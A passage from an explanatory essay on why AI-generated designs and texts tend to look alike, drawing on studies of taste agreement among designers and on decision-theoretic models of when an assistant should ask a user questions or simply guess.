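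Among native English speakers, the similarity score for metaphors was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 with AI-generated ideas. Among non-native speakers, who wrote more varied metaphors without AI, it rose from 0.398 to 0.451. When people kept their own ideas, the similarity of their metaphors did not differ significantly from that of people who wrote alone. But when the researchers included the explanations, this group's texts had also become more alike. AI help apparently reduced variety in whatever the model supplied, whether ideas or wording.

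Individual writers often benefited. A separate panel of 351 people rated metaphors written with AI ideas about three to four points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation, without knowing which ones had involved AI. Native speakers also gained nearly five points for novelty and surprise. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors.

Models that were told about individual writers still produced less varied work than the writers did. Dong and Yakura gave three models each writer's background, including age, education, first language and politics, and had them write metaphors as that person. At standard settings, even the most varied set of simulated metaphors had about three-quarters of the diversity of those people wrote alone. An assistant that knows a user's age and first language may still give that user much the same ideas it gives everyone else.

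But suggesting five ready-made ideas is an unusually restrictive way to use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people chat freely with GPT-5 Mini. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group had access to the assistant. The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus for originality and the other half one for technical quality.

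Most participants with access to AI asked for at least one complete draft, and those first drafts were very alike. Many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. Participants then revised the drafts heavily. On embedding-based measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the final texts were. The final texts were still more alike than those written without AI, significantly so in 19 of 28 tests.

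The bonus for originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, though not as varied as unaided writing. The smaller story trial had a similar but inconclusive result. People offered this bonus kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. Stories with little copied text were about as varied as unaided ones, but participants chose how much to copy, so this may be because people with unusual ideas copied less.

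Earlier experiments had broadly similar results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises studies in which AI help made essays, stories and lists of ideas more alike across authors. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI left the core content intact but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

### Where a website becomes generic

Websites differ from stories because many site owners can't rewrite the result themselves. Shin and colleagues list six steps in building a site by describing it to a model: choosing a tool, writing a prompt, having the model generate the code, looking at the page, asking for changes and, optionally, publishing. They think a site is most likely to become generic when the owner writes the first prompt and when they ask for changes.

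Most tools start building right after the first prompt. Of the six that Shin and colleagues tried, only Replit asked for more detail when a prompt was too short. Once the owner has a page in front of her, she may fixate on it, which psychologists and designers call design fixation. She may ask for a larger heading or a friendlier typeface without considering that the page could have a different structure. Some of her requests may also break something, which discourages further experiments, and she can't repair code she doesn't understand.

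Jo and Raghavan found that people's revisions restored much of the variety in their writing, but their participants could change any sentence by hand. Revision may restore less variety to a website if every change has to go through the model that made the page, though this is only a guess.

### The web was converging before generative AI

Designers were complaining that all websites looked the same well before chatbots could build them, and there is evidence that they were right. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021), Goree, Crandall and colleagues studied 227,802 archived images of 10,482 websites, paying particular attention to the home pages of 100 large companies from 2003 to 2019. They measured the distance between two layouts by how much work it would take to rearrange one page's blocks to match the other's. The companies' sites became less alike until 2007, but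 the average distance between their layouts fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019.

Layouts also converged in separate samples of popular sites and of sites nominated for design awards. Colours did not, even though they had converged among the 100 companies. The sites' own code became less similar over the period, which rules out simple copying as the main explanation. But a growing number of sites used the same libraries (packages of ready-made code), and sites that shared the library Bootstrap tended to have similar layouts. Some of the eleven experienced designers who spoke to the researchers described relying on templates and borrowed code. Goree and colleagues also point to the need for pages to work on phones.

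Websites can therefore become more alike without generative AI, and some of the sameness in AI-made pages may simply reflect the web that the models learned from. AI may still add to that sameness, but the data stop in 2019, and testing for an effect would require comparing sites made with and without AI in the same year. If anything, the history makes an effect more plausible, because Bootstrap also gave many people the same starting point, and many of them kept it. Shin and colleagues see an important difference in that a team that adopts Bootstrap knows it is using a shared framework, while someone who describes a page in her own words may believe she could get anything, even though the model falls back on the same familiar patterns.

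### Sameness is not the same as poor fit

Suppose ten café owners all want a warm-looking page with a menu and a map. Ten nearly identical pages would suit them all, while ten pages in randomly chosen styles would be more varied but please fewer of them. Sameness is judged by comparing results with each other, and poor fit by comparing one result with what one person wanted, so either can occur without the other. A page can easily be distinctive because it misses what the person wanted. When Rusia and colleagues tested eighteen further models, Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality, higher than the human designs, but met only 73.7% of the criteria.

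Similar results suggest a poor fit only when people want different things. None of the measurements above establishes this, because nobody asked clients whether they would have preferred another design. The criteria in *Design Creativity Bench* cover whether the mortgage form shows the right loan amount, but not whether the lender likes it. In the writing experiment, a panel of strangers gave the ratings, rather than the writers themselves.

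In some cases, people probably do want the same thing. Goree and colleagues note that familiar layouts can make sites easier to use. An unusual design adds little to a settings page, and settings pages varied the least of any screen type in the benchmark. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that whether sameness is a problem depends on the task, and that adding variety everywhere can spoil tasks where users want a uniform answer. Sameness is more of a problem for a café's name, logo and photographs, which are partly meant to distinguish it from other cafés.

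This also means an owner's satisfaction on delivery is weak evidence that the page fits. She may love the cream page on its own and reject it after seeing that the bakery has the same one. Her preference depended partly on other people's pages, which neither she nor the assistant had considered. Better information about those pages would help her. Jo and Raghavan's participants departed further from the assistant's text when they gained by standing out, but they had been told they were in a competition.

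Sameness can also be a loss for people other than the owners. Every owner on a street may be happy with a cream page, even after seeing the others, while residents and visitors find the street duller and a local style of lettering disappears. The writers in Dong and Yakura's study had good reason to accept AI ideas that raised their own ratings, but the range of metaphors narrowed. An assistant that better recognised what each owner wants would reduce sameness only as far as owners' wishes differ. To reduce it further, the assistant would have to give some owners a page they liked less for the benefit of people who are not its principals.

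## How much of taste is shared between people?

An assistant can rely more on its own taste when people's tastes are similar. A well-made default page can serve everyone who wants that kind of page, but a cream page is wrong for an owner who wanted a black one, however beautifully it is made.

### Hume's good judges

In the classic discussion, "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume begins with two common opinions that conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so arguing about taste is pointless. The other is that some comparisons have a right answer, and anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a study of disagreement among designers, quotes the first opinion as Hume's own, but he reports it and then qualifies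 it.

Hume's solution relies on people who are unusually good at noticing what a work contains. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. A good judge of art has similarly fine perception, along with good sense, long practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of such judges.

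Hume accepts that even good judges cannot settle disagreements that come from differences in temperament or in the customs of their age or country. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. On this account, an experienced designer can tell the coffee-shop owner that her grey lettering is hard to read against the photograph, but has no authority to tell her that a calm page is better than a lively one.

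The best-known difficulty is identifying the good judges. If they are the people who admire the best works, and the best works are the ones they admire, the argument is circular. Hume replies that whether someone has practice or prejudices is a question of fact, which we can investigate. That works fairly well for fine perception, as the key in the cask showed. It works less well for practice, because to tell whether someone had practised on the right works, we would already need to know which works are good. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson, in "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" (2002), thinks it is harder to explain why someone who is happy with what she already likes should care what ideal judges prefer.

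AI developers face both difficulties in practice. The raters who compare outputs during training help set a model's standard, and somebody has to choose those raters. The café owner may also reasonably care more about her customers' opinion than the raters'.

### What designers agree about

Professional designers have the practice that Hume asked for, but they still often disagree. Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make mobile app screens from 100 descriptions. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, then judged the same 600 pairs, choosing between two versions of a screen each time. Two designers made the same choice 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their agreement was 0.248 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

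This result limits how well any single default can do. If every pair of screens had divided the designers in the same proportion, 62.4% agreement would mean a split of about 15 to 5. If some splits were closer and others more lopsided, the average majority would be smaller. So even an assistant that always chose the version most of these designers preferred would have chosen wrongly for at least nearly a quarter of them on average.

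Designers agreed most about forms, at 72%, and least about login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of legal terms, at 54% to 57%. Peng and colleagues think designers agree more about structured screens with one obvious main action. That does not explain the low agreement about login screens, which are usually among the simplest screens.

The researchers asked for reasons behind the choices on 106 pairs that had split the designers almost evenly. Thirteen designers replied, and GPT-5 grouped their explanations. They disagreed about how much information and how many functions to show at once, and about large decorative images. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium. These look like Hume's blameless differences, and the coffee-shop request leaves most of the same choices open.

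However, the amount of taste people appear to share depends partly on how much the options differ in quality. Both versions of every screen came from strong models, and three-quarters of the designers' answers were "better" rather than "much better". If one screen in each pair had been unreadable, the designers would surely have agreed more often.

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shared standards from personal taste. Most of them work for Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals, through which they recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries. Four models responded to each of 93 prompts for landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The professionals compared the results in pairs, rated each one from 1 to 5 for adherence to the prompt, usability and visual appeal, and explained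 their choices. Their roughly 15,000 judgments covered three stages of work: ideation (finding a direction), mockup (developing it) and refinement (making small corrections).

Hopkins and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more about adherence to the prompt than about visual appeal. They largely agreed when a design had an obvious fault, such as illegible text or a layout that didn't show what mattered most. Among competent designs, rankings depended more on personal preference. By the refinement stage, ratings for usability and visual appeal were strongly correlated (0.82). The same designs may have been good in both respects, or people may think a page works better when they like how it looks.

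The researchers measured agreement at each stage with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. If five people ranked at random, W would average 0.2.

| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

Evaluators agreed more about advertisements in the later stages, when they focused on things they could check, such as lettering and contrast. They agreed less about landing pages as the stages progressed. At the ideation stage, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons. By refinement, all four models averaged roughly 4 out of 5, and evaluators increasingly gave personal preference as the reason for their choice.

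We should expect something similar as models improve, because once every model meets the shared standards, the remaining differences between their pages are mostly matters of taste. But lower agreement does not prove that people have strong individual tastes, since evaluators who hardly cared which of four similar pages they got would also rank them inconsistently. The figures are also rough, because only about five people judged each type of work.

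A larger study, *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), found only a small difference in agreement between structure and style. It collected ratings of 1,395 web pages from professional designers and kept those of 44 designers after quality checks. Three designers rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after studying 40 examples of what the scores meant. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for layout (0.431) and lowest for colour (0.328). People may therefore share standards of layout somewhat more than standards of colour, but these designers often disagreed about both.

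The study also provides a statistical version of Hume's joint verdict. The average of three designers' ratings had a reliability of 0.637, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.37 for one designer's ratings. Because averaging cancels out individual differences, it is a good way to find out what designers in general think, but it can't show what one particular designer, or one café owner, would like.

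### Can models recognise good design?

Deng and colleagues tested whether seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, could both make good pages and recognise them. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' average. The researchers call this moderate, but disagreement among the designers limits how high the correlation can go. Given that disagreement, one designer's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.49 with the average of three others. By this rough comparison, the models predict the panel's average rating about as well as another designer would.

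AI models are much worse at saying what is wrong with a page. Deng and colleagues created 660 test cases by deliberately damaging a page's typography, layout, spacing, colour or consistency. A model saw both versions and had to say which was damaged, which qualities had suffered and where. Claude Opus 5 identified the damaged page about 91% of the time but got all three answers right in only 24.7% of cases, and no other model did better. Two Qwen models gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original more than 80% of the time.

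The models then tried to repair the damaged pages by editing the code, using their own diagnoses. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 75.6% of cases, about three times as often as it gave a complete diagnosis. Across the seven models, the association between identifying the problem and fixing it on the same page ranged from 0.07 to 0.44, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect association. Some models apparently found the fault in the code without needing to see the page. Without a screenshot, Kimi K3's success rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, while Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

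A correct diagnosis raised the success rates of the three models tested by 9 to 24 percentage points compared with repairing the same pages without a diagnosis. An incorrect one lowered Kimi K3's rate by 17.5 points. Judging and making are therefore related but partly separate abilities.

When the seven models built pages from written requirements, their average scores ranged from 2.78 to 3.18 out of 5. GPT-5.4 gave these scores, and the researchers adjusted them to match the designers' scale. Kimi K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons with other models, some of them very weak, but its average score was only 3.18. A model can therefore rank high among other models and still produce fairly ordinary designs.

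A perfect score on the tests would show only that a model had mastered shared standards. The guidelines behind the tests include accessibility rules, such as a minimum contrast between text and background, and industry conventions, such as spacing in multiples of eight pixels.

### General quality and personal wishes

Experiments with written answers are another way to estimate how much one person's wants overlap with what people want in general. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Other models, including many reward models, had to pick the answer that suited the user without seeing the list or the user's history.

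Without the user's history and list, Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject, and most of the other off-the-shelf models scored between 60% and 75%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the history and list, Gemini's accuracy was 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues attribute the models' success without this information to the overlap between what a user wants and what people generally consider a good answer. In their example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice about communicating with a supervisor, which many people would consider good advice.

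A judge who recognised the better answer in half of the cases and tossed a coin in the rest would score 75%. On this simple reading, general good judgment is enough to choose correctly in about half of these cases at best, and the rest require knowledge of the user.

The real overlap may be smaller. Human raters gave the unsuitable answers lower marks for general quality, with helpfulness averaging 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the suitable answers. A model could therefore sometimes choose correctly just by picking the better-written answer. Gemini 3 Flash was also judging answers it had written itself. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of common function words distinguished the two kinds of answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style reveals little about which answer is suitable, but several of the reward models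 did no better than the classifier. Since the lists mostly concern what an answer should discuss, the results don't measure how much people's tastes in prose or page design overlap.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compares individual users' rankings of AI models with a ranking based on everyone's combined votes. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The paper ranks up to 20 models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times.

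The correlation between individual and combined rankings depended heavily on the method. It averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change after each vote, but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method, which fits a set of strengths to all of a user's votes together. With Bradley-Terry, the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users.

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the combined ranking is a poor guide for most people. That may be true, but both figures come from the same votes, and the lower one could largely reflect a shortage of data. Someone who votes 25 times on 20 models sees each model two or three times on average, and the Bradley-Terry method can give an extreme score to a model that won its only comparison. Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models separately from each half would show how much of the difference is noise. The users also asked about different things,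 so someone may have preferred a model because it was better at programming, rather than because it suited their taste.

Some of the variation seems to be real rather than noise, because the researchers could partly predict each user's model scores from the topics and writing style of the user's questions. On a standardised scale, the average error was 0.450 for both Elo and Bradley-Terry scores. Predicting the average user's scores for everyone gave errors of 0.688 for Elo and 0.510 for Bradley-Terry, so knowing about the user reduced the error by 35% and 12%. But the test group contained only 18 people, and the researchers used the same 18 to choose the predictor's design, which probably made it look more accurate than it was.

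Peng and colleagues found a similar hint of stable personal taste in design. A model trained on one designer's choices correctly predicted 60.2% of that designer's other choices, while a model trained on all 20 designers, with 20 times as much data, predicted 57.5%. The gain is small, so either the designers' stable differences were modest or the model captured little of them.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

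All of these studies assume that a choice reveals a preference the person already had. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt this in "Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions" (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose to play the safe bet but set a higher selling price for the risky one. In one experiment, 73% of participants set a higher price for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

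Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. If so, neither the price nor the choice is the person's true preference. In *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a collection they edited, they and other researchers argue that people often form a preference when they need one, and that how they are asked affects what they prefer.

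People's taste can be unsettled, just as their preferences between bets can. In "Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction" (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to keep. Students who first had to analyse their reasons tended to choose different posters from the others, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their posters. Peng and colleagues noticed that their designers sometimes changed an answer while deciding. Some of the apparent disagreement between designers may therefore come from each designer's own uncertainty.

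Inferring preferences is less promising when people construct them while choosing. If the café owner has no settled view about typefaces, the assistant can't infer a complete preference, even from a perfect record of her past choices. Tests that give a simulated user fixed hidden preferences don't cover this case. The assistant can still try to predict which page she would be glad to have, but the answer may depend on which pages she sees and how it asks about them.

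This doesn't clearly favor the assistant's own taste. If the first finished page the owner sees is cream, she may come to like cream partly because of that page, and she might have been equally happy with a green one. Her approval would then be weak evidence that the assistant's taste matches hers. Even if the assistant's taste is better, that doesn't settle whether the assistant should lead her. Asking her also influences her, since a question like "Do you want it warm or modern?" prompts her to think of the page in those terms.

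Some preferences are harder to shape. An owner who has hated curly script since childhood will probably reject it however the assistant asks, and she is unlikely to start liking text she can't read. An assistant can trust a preference more if it stays the same when the question is asked in different ways. If the owner picks a dark page over a light one, picks it again when it appears beside three others, and still likes it the next day, she probably prefers it.

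## When is a guess better than a question?

An assistant that can't rely on shared taste needs to learn about its user, and the most direct way is to ask. But every question takes some of the coffee-shop owner's time, and many answers wouldn't change her page. Decision theory offers a standard way to weigh the time a question takes against the benefit of the answer.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if someone learns something before making it. Ronald Howard set out the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966). An assistant can apply it by estimating how good the best page it could make now would be. It then does the same for each answer the owner might give, and weights the results by how likely each answer is. The value of a question q is the difference:

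VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(after y) − V(now)

Here y is each possible answer, and V is the expected value of the best page the assistant could make. The assistant should ask only if VoI(q) is greater than the value lost by asking.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a user wants a light page and a 30% chance that she wants a dark one. The right page is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 5. Guessing "light" is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 on average, while asking first guarantees 10, so her answer is worth 1.5. Her answer would be worth only 0.25 if the chance of "light" were 95%, or 0.3 if the chance stayed at 70% but the wrong page were worth 9 to her. A question is therefore valuable when the assistant is unsure which page she wants and the difference matters to her. Her answer is worth nothing if the assistant would make the same page whatever she said.

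Whether a question is worth asking can depend on the user's purpose. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives the example of a picture of a family having breakfast. The type of wood in the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

Some systems instead ask whatever would most reduce their uncertainty, which can lead them to ask about things the user doesn't care about. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. The uncertainty-based methods gave answers of similar quality but, with one of the models tested, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, a simulated household assistant cooked for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy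 milk. The value-of-information method asked about an eleventh as many questions as an assistant that always asked, and satisfied nearly the same share of preferences, about half.

The rule depends on the accuracy of the probabilities it uses. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task and the rule needed no tuning. But in a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, when the penalty for asking was highest, the rule asked too many questions and scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy less well in diagnosis than in animal guessing.

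### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz applied similar reasoning to everyday software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step. His example is LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

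The best choice depends on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose, for illustration, that opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't, and asking is worth 0.8 if she wants it and 0.6 if she doesn't. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and 75%, and open the calendar when it is above 75%. If the user is absorbed in another task, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, so LookOut should need a higher probability before opening it.

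Several of Horvitz's twelve principles are meant to limit the trouble a wrong guess causes. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week instead of picking a day. It also let users edit its guesses or dismiss them with a word.

For a web page, the assistant can only guess what the owner wants or ask. If the assistant is nearly sure that the owner doesn't want a dark page, it should make a light one without asking. Questions are most useful when the odds of the owner wanting either one are closer to even.

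### A model with two groups of users

Park and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this choice. Each user has a yes-or-no preference about each of n features of the result. Users fall into two groups with opposite preferences, like the travellers who prefer museums and those who prefer restaurants. Members of a group are not identical, because each preference flips to the other group's with probability p. The assistant knows p and the size of the groups, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k features, receives correct answers and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

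U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. One question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

With ten features, two equal groups and p = 0.1, an assistant that asks nothing has an even chance of getting each preference wrong. It gets five wrong on average, so U = 10 − 0 − 5 = 5.

Now suppose the assistant asks about one feature and assumes that the other nine match the answer. Each guess is right if neither preference has flipped (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both have (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so it is wrong with probability 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Nine guesses produce 9 × 0.18 = 1.62 errors on average, so U = 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38, and the assistant should ask. A second question would lower U to 6.56. Its answer would give the assistant no reason to change its remaining guesses, because agreement with the first answer would support them and disagreement would leave the two groups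 equally likely.

If p rises to 0.4, one answer reveals much less about the other preferences. Each guess based on that answer is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so nine guesses produce an expected 9 × 0.48 = 4.32 errors and U = 10 − 1 − 4.32 = 4.68. Guessing without asking gives U = 5, so the assistant should not ask. With ten features and equal groups, asking and not asking break even at p = 1/3.

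In the last case, p is 0.1 again, but one group contains 90% of users. An assistant that asks nothing gives everyone what the majority usually wants. On average, a majority user finds one feature wrong and gets 9, while a minority user finds nine wrong and gets 1. The average across all users is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.

If the assistant asks one question, a typical answer only confirms what it would have guessed. An unusual answer is equally likely to come from a majority user whose preference has flipped (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) or a minority user whose preference hasn't (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), so the assistant has no reason to change its other guesses, which are still wrong 18% of the time. Utility is again 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38, so the assistant should guess instead of asking.

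| Larger group | p | Ask nothing | Ask one question | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 5 | 7.38 | Ask |
| 50% | 0.4 | 5 | 4.68 | Guess |
| 90% | 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.38 | Guess |

With ten features and p = 0.1, guessing becomes the better choice once the majority exceeds about 80% of users.

Asking is also more useful when there are more features, because one answer can improve all the remaining guesses. With a 90% majority and p = 0.05, guessing does better than asking one question when there are ten features (8.6 against 8.1) but worse when there are thirty (25.8 against 26.2). A web page has far more than thirty open choices, which favours asking, though knowing what the user wants for one choice probably helps little in guessing many of the others.

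### When the minority counts for more

The 8.2 average in the last example combines majority users, who get 9, with minority users, who get 1. If the assistant instead asks one question and assumes that the other preferences match the answer, both groups average 7.38. Each majority user loses 1.62 points and each minority user gains 6.38. The overall average falls because majority users outnumber minority users nine to one. Asking is still better if a point for a minority user matters at least 2.3 times as much as a point for a majority user.

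Park and colleagues express this concern in a formula that raises each user's utility to the power 1 − γ before combining them. When γ is 0, only the average matters. As γ grows, the users who do worst count for more, and in the limit only they count.

Concern about inequality changes the guesses as well as the number of questions. Suppose the groups are equal, p = 0.1, and the assistant asks nothing. A trip with ten museums would score an average of 9 with museum lovers and 1 with restaurant lovers, while five museums and five restaurants would average 5 with each group. The overall average is 5 either way, but about 17% of users would find every choice wrong with ten museums, compared with almost nobody with the mixed plan. Hedging works for an itinerary because people can enjoy each stop separately. The model doesn't allow for features that clash, such as a page that is half cream and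 half black, which might please nobody.

The more inequality matters, the more the assistant should ask, but only up to a point. In one example, with 25 features, equal groups and p = 0.1, the best number of questions rises from four at γ = 2 to six at γ = 5, then falls to two at γ = 10. More questions help at first because very bad results come from putting a user in the wrong group, and questions make that less likely. But unless the assistant asks about every feature, some user may disagree with every remaining guess and get zero utility. If only these worst cases count, the best policy is to make them as rare as possible by asking nothing and hedging over as many features as possible. Asking about every feature doesn't help, because with ten features, for example, ten questions leave every user with 10 − 10 = 0.

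### Ten kinds of sushi

To test the model on real preferences, Park and colleagues used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They counted each person's top two as likes and the other eight as dislikes. The assistant had to work out all ten preferences, asking about the most informative kinds first and guessing the most likely values for the rest. This time the penalty for each question was 0.3 instead of 1.

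Average welfare was highest with four questions, but this favoured people with common tastes. Questions began to raise the average only at the third. The best number of questions was nine with γ = 5 and all ten with γ = 10. Asking all ten gave every person the same utility, 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7.

The best number of questions depends on how much inequality matters, as the model predicts. But it rose without falling again, because a question lowers a person's score by only 0.3, less than a wrong guess does, and even a person who answers all ten ends up well above zero. Ten is also one more question than necessary, since everyone likes exactly two kinds under this coding and nine answers determine the tenth. The assistant apparently didn't take full advantage of this.

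### Why guesses make results alike

In the example with the 90% majority, the assistant asks no questions and gives everyone the same result, even though two users picked at random would disagree about three of the ten features on average. When the groups are equal and the assistant asks one question, it produces only two different results, although there are 1,024 possible combinations of preferences.

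Park and colleagues prove that choosing one best response for each set of answers is never worse for welfare than choosing at random. A good guesser therefore gives the same result to two users who have said the same things, and any difference they didn't mention disappears. If café owners specify their colours but not their layouts, their designs will vary in colour but not in layout. In the example with 25 features, results varied more when the assistant asked more questions.

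The assistant could add variety by guessing at random in proportion to what people want, but it would guess wrong more often. In the 90% example, each guess would be right about 70% of the time instead of 82%.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, with a model in which the user decides how much to say. Each user's taste is a point on a scale, such as how long a text should be, and most people are close to the average. A more precise description takes more effort. The assistant combines the description with its knowledge of people in general, so its result falls between what the user described and the average taste. For example, if descriptions are typically off by as much as people's tastes differ from the average, the assistant gives equal weight to both, and someone two units from the average gets a result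 that is, on average, one unit from it. A user can also do the job herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

Castro and colleagues prove that users then divide into up to three groups. People with common tastes say nothing and accept the default. Those with less common tastes describe what they want, giving more detail the more unusual it is. People with the most unusual tastes work without the assistant. The worst mismatches affect people whose tastes are just close enough to the average that correcting the default isn't worth the effort.

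Earlier sections attributed sameness to raters' preference for the familiar and to favourites that models acquire in training. Neither cause applies here, because the assistant knows exactly what the population wants and every user acts sensibly. Better training alone would therefore not remove all of the sameness.

The effect can also build up. If developers train the next assistant on these results, it will learn a narrower range of tastes than users have, and unusual users will need even more effort to get what they want. The results eventually become identical if everyone uses the assistant and nobody's taste lies beyond some limit, but some variety always survives if users can work without it. Real developers don't train models only on the previous model's output, so this is a tendency more than a forecast.

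### How far the assumptions hold

In Park and colleagues' model, the assistant knows how common each taste is, but a real assistant may be wrong about this. Suppose it believes that 90% of café owners share a taste when only 60% do. It will guess, and its users will average 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 instead of the 7.38 they would get if it asked one question. If it never asks, it may not discover its error. Satisfaction scores might not reveal the error either. In Castro and colleagues' model, moving the default slightly away from the average barely affects overall satisfaction, because nearly as many users gain as lose.

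The 90% example also makes the simplifying assumption that each question subtracts 1 from the result. If each subtracts only 0.3, asking one question yields 8.08, still less than the 8.2 from guessing, but asking two yields 8.42. One unusual answer leaves the assistant undecided between the groups, and a second makes the minority nine times as likely as the majority. Asking the second question only after an unusual first answer is better still, yielding 8.58. An assistant that looks only one question ahead, as the methods of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues do, would miss this and guess.

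Questions also differ in how much effort they take. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports a study in which 76 people tried to recreate pictures with either an ordinary assistant or one trained to ask better questions. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, but the questions and answers were longer, and the exchange averaged 267 words instead of 195. They still finished sooner, in about 440 seconds instead of 534. The number of questions alone would therefore overstate how much effort the training saved. Dong and colleagues, who apply the same penalty to every question, acknowledge that this is a simplification.

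Asking can still be better than guessing when some answers are wrong. In the first example, with equal groups and p = 0.1, asking would yield 6.03 even if one answer in five were wrong at random, compared with 5 for guessing. Leading questions are more of a problem, because if the wording gets nearly everyone to say "warm", the answer hardly helps the assistant tell one owner from another.

The assumption that matters most for everyday use is that the exchange ends when the assistant delivers the result. The café owner can look at her page and reply "darker, please". A draft then does the work of a question, but only users who dislike it have to respond. If asking costs every user c and correcting a wrong guess costs r, then an assistant whose guess is right with probability g should draft first whenever

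(1 − g) · r < c

If a guess is right 80% of the time, guessing is better than asking as long as a correction takes less than five times as much effort as a question. A draft can also reveal preferences that the user forms only after seeing it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether an assistant could take this into account. Their method, REVOIR, keeps a short list of things the user might mean and simulates what would happen if it asked a question or made an immediate attempt, including any correction the user would make. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer was final; in the other, the simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method they compared asked more questions. However, the users were simulated and the tasks were factual, and people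 probably notice more easily that an answer addresses the wrong question than that a page could have looked quite different.

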